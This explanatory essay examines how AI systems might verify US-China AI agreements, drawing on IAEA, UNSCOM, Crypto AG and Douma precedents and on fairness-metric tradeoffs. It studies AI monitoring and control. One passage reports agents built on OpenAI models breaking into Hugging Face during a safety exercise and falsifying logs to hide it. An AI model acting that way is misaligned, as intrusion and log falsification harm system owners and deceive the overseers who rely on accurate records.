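# Neutrality and perceived bias in AI systems that monitor rival states

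## What would an AI monitor between rival states do?

An AI monitor between rival states would examine evidence about how those states develop advanced AI, and report, judge or act on what it finds. This would be a form of verification, the arms-control term for checking whether a state follows agreed rules instead of taking its word for it. Human inspectors have done this for nuclear material for decades, but no AI system is publicly known to do it between rivals today. The idea exists mainly in design papers by researchers who expect that governments may one day want to limit AI jointly, because AI could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build.

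### The assurance problem

If the American and Chinese governments both came to think that training ever more powerful models was too dangerous, each might still carry on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, argues that a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse limits unless it can trust others to keep them too. This assurance problem is worse if holding back alone makes a state little safer. For example, if a carelessly built system would help terrorists obtain weapons, the danger remains as long as anyone builds one.

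Whether a government holds back can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing ahead at 2 whatever its rival does, and being the only one to hold back at 0. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, which is better than racing only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure its rival will comply will therefore race. The rival will too if it reasons the same way, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. When verification works, it makes each government more confident that the other will comply.

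These numbers may be too optimistic, because a government might do best by racing while its rival holds back. In that case, trust alone cannot sustain the agreement. Cheating must also be likely to be detected and carry a penalty when it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that this temptation is real and that well-resourced states will try to evade the checks. A monitor could help whether or not the temptation exists, but only if governments believe its reports. If a government suspects the monitor of favouring its rival, a clean report on the rival will hardly change *p*.

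### What states could check, and why AI might help

Advanced AI depends on thousands of specialised chips at a time, and Scher and Thiergart start with the fact that these can be physically counted. Inspectors could visit the data centres that house the chips, record what they find, and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. They would then need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its chips' work, and a verifier could test samples of it and work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run (the long computation that produces a model). States could also test the finished model's behaviour, for instance how much it would help somebody trying to make a biological weapon.

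Baker and colleagues divide the task differently, into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check is difficult because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might combine clusters of around 5,000 chips in this way, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small facilities as well as large ones. Most of the technical methods still need years of development, though on-site inspection could often substitute for them.

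One reason to use AI is the volume of material. The activities that Baker and colleagues want to oversee use thousands of chips for several months, and even one such project would produce more logs, power readings and data traffic than a team of people could review. Monitoring a model after its release would involve still more material, because every running copy matters.

Secrecy is probably the stronger reason. The evidence that would settle a dispute includes the model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). A state least wants a rival to see these, and a human inspector who has seen them cannot forget them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out the tests instead. It might allow "zero-knowledge" verification, in which the verifier learns only whether a claim is true. They add that this depends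 on favourable developments in AI technology. Getting both sides to trust the system would also be difficult.

Speed is a weaker argument for using an AI monitor when the rules concern training, because a run that lasts for months leaves people time to investigate. It is a stronger argument when AI agents, systems that carry out online tasks by themselves, are operating. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Inspectors would arrive long after such an episode ended and would then have to work out which logs were accurate.

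### Analyst, judge, enforcer

How neutral a monitor has to be depends on how much its operators let it do.

An **analyst** sorts evidence and leaves the conclusions to people. For example, the owner of a data centre might declare that its chips spent the spring answering chatbot queries. The analyst compares the declaration with months of readings from the building's power meters and finds eleven nights when they do not match. Inspectors who look into those nights can catch a false alarm fairly easily, since they have the readings in front of them. A suspicious night that the analyst left off the list is much harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to look at it. So even in this modest role, a bias towards one state could do harm that is hard to detect.

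An AI **judge** itself declares that a state has broken the rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test how much new models help with weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. An AI judge might run those tests inside a sealed computer that neither government can open, and announce that one country's model has failed. Neutrality matters much more in this role because the announcement is an accusation between states, and the secrecy that made an AI judge attractive also prevents the accused from seeing all the grounds for it. The job also involves discretion, since somebody must decide whether a state that refuses access is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation may presume the worst. A judge could therefore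 be biased while reporting every fact accurately, by giving only one side the benefit of the doubt.

An **enforcer** stops or limits the activity. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and can control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An AI enforcer that controlled these processors could break up a suspected training run by cutting the links between chips. If it did so by mistake, the accused state would lose time to its rival before anyone heard its appeal. A government that could secretly steer the enforcer could also shut down its competitor's AI industry. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. With that safeguard, the AI system could recommend a shutdown, but people would decide whether to order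 it.

In practice the roles may overlap. If governments come to treat every flag from the analyst as proof of cheating, the analyst is in effect a judge, even if its founding documents give it a different role.

### Neutrality, impartiality, perceived bias and legitimacy

A football match between Brazil and Argentina is enough to illustrate the difference between these words, which people often use interchangeably.

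*Neutrality* means not belonging to, depending on or serving any side in a rivalry. In a match involving Argentina, a Uruguayan referee with no ties to either team is neutral, while an Argentine referee is not, even if he is honest.

*Impartiality* means judging each side by the same standard, whatever the verdict. Suppose the Uruguayan awards Brazil three penalties and Argentina none. He is still impartial if Argentina's defenders committed three fouls in the penalty area and he would have penalized Brazil's defenders for the same fouls. An equal number of penalties would not show that he was impartial. Either referee, the Argentine or the Uruguayan, could pass or fail this test.

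*Perceived bias* is a party's belief that the referee or the monitor favours another party, whether or not this is true. Argentina's players may conclude from the three penalties that the referee is against them. They may be wrong, but the belief will shape how they behave for the rest of the match.

A body has *legitimacy* when those subject to it accept that it has the right to judge or constrain them. The referee still has legitimacy if the Argentine players protest and then line up for the kick, but he has lost it if they walk off the pitch, even if every decision was correct.

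Whether a monitor is neutral, whether it is impartial, and whether states trust and obey it are separate questions that need separate evidence. A model built by an American company would not be neutral between Washington and Beijing, but researchers could still test whether it was impartial. Chinese officials might not believe the results. Even if they did, they might not obey a ruling they thought mistaken.

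### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the United States and China as the two parties. Those governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to a next exchange "by November", while Beijing used the term AI and wrote "in November".

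A larger gap was the lack of a clear definition of "incident". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In October 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed similar topics for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including deadlines for reports and consequences for failing to make them. Such consequences would bring the channel closer to a set of enforceable rules, but they were only a forecast of the agenda, and nobody had agreed to them.

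Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American in the dialogue, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he hoped to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

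Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the agreement open. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quoted him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". These would be very different rules to verify. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI in general to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

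Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A US rule that further restricts China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two men met, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

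The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the November exchange for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. There is no known report that it took place.

The announced agreements do not create a monitor. An incident channel carries whatever each government chooses to tell the other, so it cannot verify a claim when a government's word is not enough. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised the case of AI agents that get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An analyst that both sides trusted might help by reconstructing what the agents had done, but the agreements do not provide for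 one. A treaty might, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in the same article that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

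## What happened when earlier inspectors were suspected of taking sides?

Governments have accused several international inspectorates of secretly working for an enemy. Some of these accusations were true, and others have little evidence to support them. The closest precedent for an AI monitor is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) work in Iran, because suspicion there fell on the inspectors' software as well as the inspectors.

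### The IAEA's software in Iran

The IAEA, an autonomous agency within the UN system, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it must declare its nuclear sites and material and let inspectors verify what it declares. In 2015 it also promised six world powers to limit its nuclear work and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief.

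Inspectors compare a state's declarations with what they find on site and with outside information, which can include satellite images, scientific papers and material from other governments. To cope with the volume, the agency rebuilt its computer systems between 2015 and 2018 in a project called Mosaic. According to the IAEA (2018), the project cost €41 million, and 150 in-house staff developed more than 20 applications. Many of these do office work, such as planning inspections and digitising old records. Others gather and analyse evidence, and they helped the agency go from collecting tens of thousands of open-source items a year to 140 million.

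*Data Fusion at Scale* (Claude, Coyne and Calle, 2017), written by three members of the agency's staff, describes the agency's main analytical system, the Collaborative Analysis Platform. The platform merges data from the agency's various systems and combines machine learning with tools that people operate. According to *Detection of undeclared nuclear material and activities using the Collaborative Analysis Platform*, by Iancu, Wilson and colleagues, the teams that evaluate each country can use it to compare hundreds of millions of items with a state's declarations and look for signs of undeclared nuclear work. The software therefore helps analyse the evidence but does not decide whether a state has broken the rules.

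Palantir's part in this became public in May 2018. Peter Thiel, a prominent supporter of Donald Trump, and his partners had built the American data-analysis company with CIA funding. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the IAEA, and that the resulting tool was at the analytical core of Mosaic. The tool mapped the ties between people, places and nuclear material, and helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled visits. They had made 60 such visits in Iran since 2016.

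Critics often describe the whole platform as Palantir's. Robinson, for example, writes in *The IAEA and OPCW* that Palantir developed Mosaic. Bloomberg's reporting supports the narrower claim that Palantir supplied an important component of a system that the agency's own staff largely built. The IAEA's announcement of the finished project does not mention the company, and this omission is unlikely to have reassured anyone who already knew of its involvement.

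Diplomats and international officials told Bloomberg that they were worried about Thiel's closeness to Trump, who was then threatening to leave the 2015 agreement and soon did. Another worry was that false data could enter Palantir's software. Days earlier, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had announced that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had stolen 55,000 files and 183 CDs about nuclear weapons work from Tehran. Parties to the dispute wanted the IAEA to vet the material, and Palantir's tool was the obvious way to do it. Andreas Persbo, head of the verification organisation Vertic, said of false assumptions in such software, "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real." Ali Vaez, who ran the Iran project at the International Crisis Group, warned that even a little false information could set off a flurry of unnecessary inspections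 and wreck the agreement.

This can happen even if the software favours no one. If one forged letter in the archive links an Iranian engineer to a warehouse, the program will connect the engineer to his real colleagues and the warehouse to its real suppliers, and inspectors will see what looks like a network. Genuine documents can mislead too, because Israel chooses which ones to hand over and has no reason to include any that help Iran.

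An IAEA spokesman replied that the data programme ran in a secure environment and within the agency's legal framework, but did not address whether the software or the data biased inspectors. The agency's findings were better evidence in its favour. By then it had certified Iran's compliance ten times, including after Trump, who wanted to abandon the agreement, took office. If Washington had controlled the agency, its findings would have helped him more. But the findings do not show whether the agency chose its inspection targets fairly.

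### The accusations of June 2025

After the United States left the agreement, Iran expanded its nuclear work. By mid-2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. On 9 June the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's 35-nation board that Iran had not credibly explained man-made uranium particles found at three undeclared sites, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*.

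The next day Iran's Fars news agency published a much more serious charge against the inspectors. Its source in Iranian intelligence claimed that captured Israeli documents proved the IAEA had given Israel Tehran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. TASS relayed the claim in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty-based rules for inspection. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that this was the board's first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

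Iranian officials then blamed the IAEA for the war. Western websites hostile to the agency also blamed its software. TRANSCEND's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* attributed the case against Iran to a Palantir algorithm, and ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (2025) repeated an Iranian fear that Mosaic was helping Israel to track scientists for assassination. These articles are evidence that the suspicion spread, but they do little to show it was right. It also reached Mona Ali Khalil, a former IAEA legal officer, who wrote in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report on Iran, and noted that the company had announced a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. An Iranian official could reasonably distrust a supplier that works for the Israeli military, even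 if its software at the IAEA does nothing improper.

The uranium particles are difficult to reconcile with the claim that an algorithm invented the case, because they are physical evidence that no program could have put there. Outside intelligence may well have influenced where inspectors looked for them, since a rival leader, Netanyahu, had publicly named one of the three sites, Turquzabad, in a 2018 speech to the UN. Even so, the samples taken there contained uranium.

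In *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, written in 2025 for the British defence think tank RUSI, Darya Dolzikova distinguishes the agency's technical staff from its board. She grants that the board is political. The United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced the resolution against Iran, and the vote was not unanimous. But she is not convinced that politics drove the staff's conclusions, because the same concerns had appeared in reports under several directors general. The staff had also reported no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme, a finding that a government looking for a reason to attack would be unlikely to have requested. Even so, Dolzikova had earlier accused Director General Grossi of being too forward on some questions, and she notes that member states with their own interests fund and staff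 the agency.

The charge of passing secrets to Israel has not been proven. According to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, the first published documents included emails about academic panel discussions and a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and such requests between ambassadors are routine. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents. The newspaper is Israeli, but other reports of the contents support its reading. The IAEA had meanwhile accused Iran of obtaining the agency's confidential documents and claimed to have "conclusive evidence", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*.

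The Jerusalem Post thought that Tehran wanted to discredit Grossi before the board could condemn it. The newspaper added that the United States and Israel had sometimes considered him too neutral towards Iran. Complaints from both sides don't prove that he was fair, because one side's complaint may be more justified.

### Grossi's reply

Grossi answered the charges in New York in October 2025. According to extracts in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), he said that nobody could believe a report would trigger military action and that this one contained nothing fundamentally new. He also rejected the idea that his agency blindly followed a mysterious AI platform. He said AI tools filtered and ordered publications and other open information, while the agency's people inspected sites and drew the conclusions.

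The only written record of his words on AI is a machine-generated summary, Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), apparently of the same press conference. The UN's own record, *Press Conference*, is a video without a transcript, and UNifeed's extracts omit the exchange. The summary's gist is still plausible because it matches what the agency's staff wrote about their system years earlier.

This defence is also incomplete. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA uses AI to help process satellite images and publications in bulk. If the AI brings up more suspicious material about one country than about another, even honest inspectors may base their conclusions on uneven evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check for this, because much of the evidence is confidential.

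Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General gave critics another argument, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate. He replied that if he pleased one country he would displease another. His reply has some merit, because Russia and China have vetoes as well as the United States, but Iran does not have one.

A monitor can apply a treaty evenly and still look partisan if the treaty binds one rival more tightly than the other. In Geneva in June 2026, a journalist asked Grossi why the IAEA dwelt on Iran when Israel had nuclear weapons. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Press Conference*, Grossi answers that Iran has joined the NPT and must comply with it, while Israel has not joined. Israel allows inspection only of specified items. On the definition used here, this is impartial, since Grossi would hold Israel to the same duties if it joined.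 But a 2025 commentary by an anonymous Tehran-based analyst for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the agency's silence about Israel's arsenal as a source of perceived bias.

Iran's complaint that the agency never condemned the attacks is similar. Citizen Digital's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* reports this as fact, while Dolzikova writes that Grossi repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear installations. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a condemnation. Grossi said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, but he avoided denouncing the attackers. He had been just as reluctant to blame Russia for endangering Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which exasperated the Ukrainians.

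### What the dispute cost

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to a Stimson Center analyst, the law banned new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the agency until Iran received guarantees for its security and its right to enrich uranium. Grossi insisted that no state could suspend its safeguards agreement.

He and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. Inspectors eventually visited all 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed, but not the three main sites that had been hit, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*. In November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand a prompt account of the enriched uranium, according to Radio Farda, the Persian service of the US-funded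 broadcaster RFE/RL. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, and Araghchi questioned the agency's "credibility and independence" (Colorado Politics' *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections* (2025)).

War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections for safety reasons. By June, Grossi was calling his channel to Tehran "broken", according to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Urges Iran to Re-engage as Nuclear Inspections Remain Suspended*. Yet later that month Iran and the United States signed a memorandum under which the agency would supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran was apparently prepared to use an agency it called biased, perhaps because no other body could do the work.

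Full inspections have not resumed. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The Persian text of the report, published by the Iranian site Tabnak, makes clear that the agency did not know whether material had been diverted and had not found that Iran was building a weapon. Two days after the report, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met.

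Suspicion of bias explains only part of this loss. The bombing interrupted the inspections before Iran passed its law, and the agency says it withdrew its people for safety. A government that expects another attack also has a reason to hide its uranium even from a neutral inspector, because accurate reports can help an enemy find targets. Pezeshkian asked the French president what guarantee Iran had against further attacks if it cooperated, a question Dolzikova considered entirely reasonable.

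### UNSCOM and its successor in Iraq

In Iraq, the inspectorate really did serve as cover for espionage. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane for aerial photographs. By the UN's count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent.

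Iraq accused the Americans on the inspection teams of spying and expelled them for a time in November 1997. Western governments found the accusation easy to dismiss, because Iraq had a long record of deceiving the inspectors. It had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995.

In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraq. Barton Gellman gave the fullest account that March in his *Post* article *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.* UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi factories and a chain of relay stations to send the pictures to Baghdad. American agents working as UNSCOM technicians hid antennas in this equipment and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Gellman based the article on US government employees and documents, and reported that UNSCOM's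 leaders did not know about the spying.

UNSCOM did eavesdropping of its own, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons from its inspectors. This served its mandate but made the secret American operation harder to tell apart from legitimate work. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to steer inspections towards its own interests, including locating Saddam Hussein.

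How Washington used the intercepts is less certain. American officials said the eavesdropping was meant to help the inspectors. The military analyst William Arkin argued in the *Post* that the choice of targets for the American and British bombing in December 1998 reflected knowledge gained through inspections. Many of the targets belonged to Saddam's security services. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied letting any government use the commission for spying.

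Butler withdrew his inspectors just before that bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The revelations a few weeks later made it almost impossible for other governments to press for its return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq refused to admit inspectors until November 2002. For almost four years nobody could check on the ground whether Iraq was rebuilding its weapons.

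The Security Council designed UNMOVIC with the scandal in mind. The new body hired its own staff as UN employees, who owed their duty to the UN and could not take instructions from their governments. It paid them from a 0.8% share of Iraq's oil revenue under the UN's oil-for-food programme, so the inspectors no longer relied on governments for experts and money. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, also wanted governments to be able to give UNMOVIC intelligence without getting inspection secrets in return. These arrangements had drawbacks, since many of the best weapons specialists work for governments, and an intelligence service may share less when it gets nothing back.

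UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The IAEA, which handled nuclear inspections, found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its own investigators later found no stockpiles either. Dolzikova notes that the IAEA had lost credibility in Washington because it had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Hiring neutral staff could address Iraq's suspicion of spying, but it could not persuade Americans who thought inspectors were easy to fool.

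### Crypto AG

For decades governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG partly because the company was Swiss. Neutrality could also attract states to a supplier of monitoring software, although Crypto AG was not itself an inspectorate. More than 120 countries, including Iran and both India and Pakistan, used its machines to encrypt diplomatic and military messages.

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 and hidden their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. Greg Miller's *Washington Post* article *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) described the operation, drawing on internal histories from both services and joint work with German and Swiss broadcasters. The company sold machines with deliberately weakened encryption. Messages still looked scrambled to customers, but American and German codebreakers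 knew the weakness and could read them far more easily than customers supposed. Most of the company's employees did not know about the operation.

One hint came in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of espionage. He knew nothing about the scheme, but after his release he began to suspect his employer and said so publicly. Several governments suspended their contracts. According to the CIA history that Miller quotes, Iran started buying again almost immediately. Despite its suspicions, it had no way to establish what was wrong with the product.

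The secret ownership and the weakened machines are well established. It is less clear which intercepted messages came from those machines, because the intelligence services also had other ways of reading foreign traffic. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. For nearly half a century in some cases, customers lacked the secrecy they had paid for. Switzerland's reputation suffered too. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. The company was so useful to the CIA because buyers saw its Swiss nationality as a guarantee of neutrality.

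### The dispute over Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated an attack that killed at least 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in response before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. In 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Syria and Russia maintained that rebels had staged the attack, and leaks from inside the organisation helped their case. An internal assessment by the inspector Ian Henderson judged it more likely that two gas cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, and another inspector complained that managers had suppressed doubts in an early draft. The OPCW's leadership replied that neither man had seen all the evidence and that both had refused to accept that it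 contradicted their views. A separate OPCW team concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, medics from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had coerced them into denying that a chemical attack had happened. On balance, the evidence supports the OPCW's finding. The leaks show that its staff disagreed, but not that Western governments dictated the result. Russia invited Henderson to address members of the Security Council in 2020 and used the dispute to question the organisation's other findings against Syria.

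### Telling capture from accusation

Intelligence services secretly controlled Crypto AG and part of UNSCOM's equipment and staff. Many honest people worked alongside both operations without noticing them. Iraq and Iran had suspicions, but the proof came from insiders and from secret documents that reached journalists. Such disclosures depend on luck, so a government facing a compromised monitor might wait a long time for one.

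Palantir's critics have not produced evidence that its software distorted an IAEA finding, and the physical samples count against the most dramatic version of their suspicion. But the company's links to the CIA and the Israeli military make it reasonable to ask whether the software did so, and Iran cannot test it for itself.

Iran's claim that the IAEA passed secrets to Israel and Syria's claim that rebels staged the Douma attack both suited governments that were themselves accused of wrongdoing. Fars published the Iranian claim two days before the IAEA's board voted, and the documents that followed did not support it. Timing and motive justify demanding strong evidence from an accuser, but they do not show that the accusation is false. Iraq had every reason to call UNSCOM's inspectors spies, for example, but some of the people working under UNSCOM's name were in fact spying.

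## What would impartial monitoring require?

An impartial monitor judges each state by the same standard, which governments could interpret in four ways: the monitor should apply the same rules to each state, give each the same scrutiny, make mistakes about each at the same rate, or make equally reliable accusations against each. All four sound fair, but in most realistic conditions a monitor cannot meet all of them, so two governments can look at the same accurate figures and disagree about whether it is biased.

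### Four tests of impartiality

The same-rules test is the easiest to apply. If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, the limit should be the same in China as in the United States. Anyone can check this by reading the agreement and the monitor's instructions.

Same scrutiny means the monitor examines both states equally closely. It would fail this test if it read every power log from one country's data centres but only a tenth of the other's, even if it applied the same rule to every log it read.

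A monitor's error rates can be described by its *detection rate*, the share of real violations it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of permitted activities it flags. If each rate is the same for both states, an honest laboratory in Shanghai is no more likely to be falsely accused than an honest one in California, and violations are equally likely to be missed in either place.

Reliability, by contrast, is the probability that a state really broke the rules when the monitor flags it. If that probability is 90% for one state and 30% for the other, foreign governments would be foolish to react to both accusations in the same way.

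In nuclear arms control, equal scrutiny has produced unequal results. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, each side had an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that this was often long enough for Russia to move its mobile missile launchers out. The United States keeps its land-based missiles in silos, which cannot be moved, so the same notice let inspectors see less in Russia than in the United States. Inspectors could have made up for this with shorter notice or more visits in Russia, but then the scrutiny would no longer have been equal.

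### When equal error rates produce unequal accusations

Suppose two states each run 1,000 workloads (jobs on a data centre's chips) and the monitor audits all of them. State A breaks the rules in 5% of its workloads and state B in 1%. The monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate for both states.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads audited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real violations | 50 | 10 |
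| Violations flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Permitted workloads flagged | 19 | about 20 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 70% | 31% |

Each state faces about 20 false accusations, but B commits so few violations that the false accusations against it outnumber the true ones by more than two to one. B's government could truthfully complain that the monitor is usually wrong when it accuses B, and A's could truthfully reply that the monitor makes mistakes about both states at the same rate.

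To make accusations against B as reliable as those against A without changing the detection rate, designers would have to cut the false alarms against B from about 20 to about 4, a rate of roughly 0.4% compared with 2% for A. A permitted workload in A would then be five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in B. The designers could instead make the monitor less accurate for A until only 31% of its accusations there were right, but this would help nobody and would mean wrongly flagging about a tenth of A's permitted workloads.

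Keeping detection unchanged may also be unrealistic, because it requires better evidence about B. If the designers only raise the threshold for flagging workloads in B, the monitor will miss more of B's real violations. For example, if the suspicion scores of honest and dishonest workloads follow bell curves of the same width, B's detection rate falls to about 72%. A could then complain that the monitor misses nearly three in ten of B's violations but only one in ten of A's.

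This conflict does not depend on the particular numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a general version of it for software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. If *v* is the share of a state's workloads that are violations and *r* is the share of accusations that are right, her equation becomes:

false-alarm rate = *v*/(1 − *v*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* × detection rate

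If *r* and the detection rate are the same for both states, only *v* can make their false-alarm rates differ, and the state with the higher *v* must have the higher false-alarm rate. The conflict therefore arises whenever the two states violate the rules at different rates and the monitor makes some false accusations. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that a system that never produces a false alarm avoids the conflict. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) adds that a monitor can still have equal detection rates and equal reliability for both states when their violation rates differ, as long as people accept unequal false-alarm rates.

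Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind. ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates.

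Designers can therefore influence which state has a grievance. Equal error rates make accusations against the state with fewer violations less reliable, while making accusations about equally reliable tends to produce more false alarms against the state with more violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the second case with two groups whose true rates are 50% and 30%. When the same cut-off applies to both, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged is similar, at 73% in the first group and 69% in the second, but the false-alarm rates are 26.7% and 9.3%.

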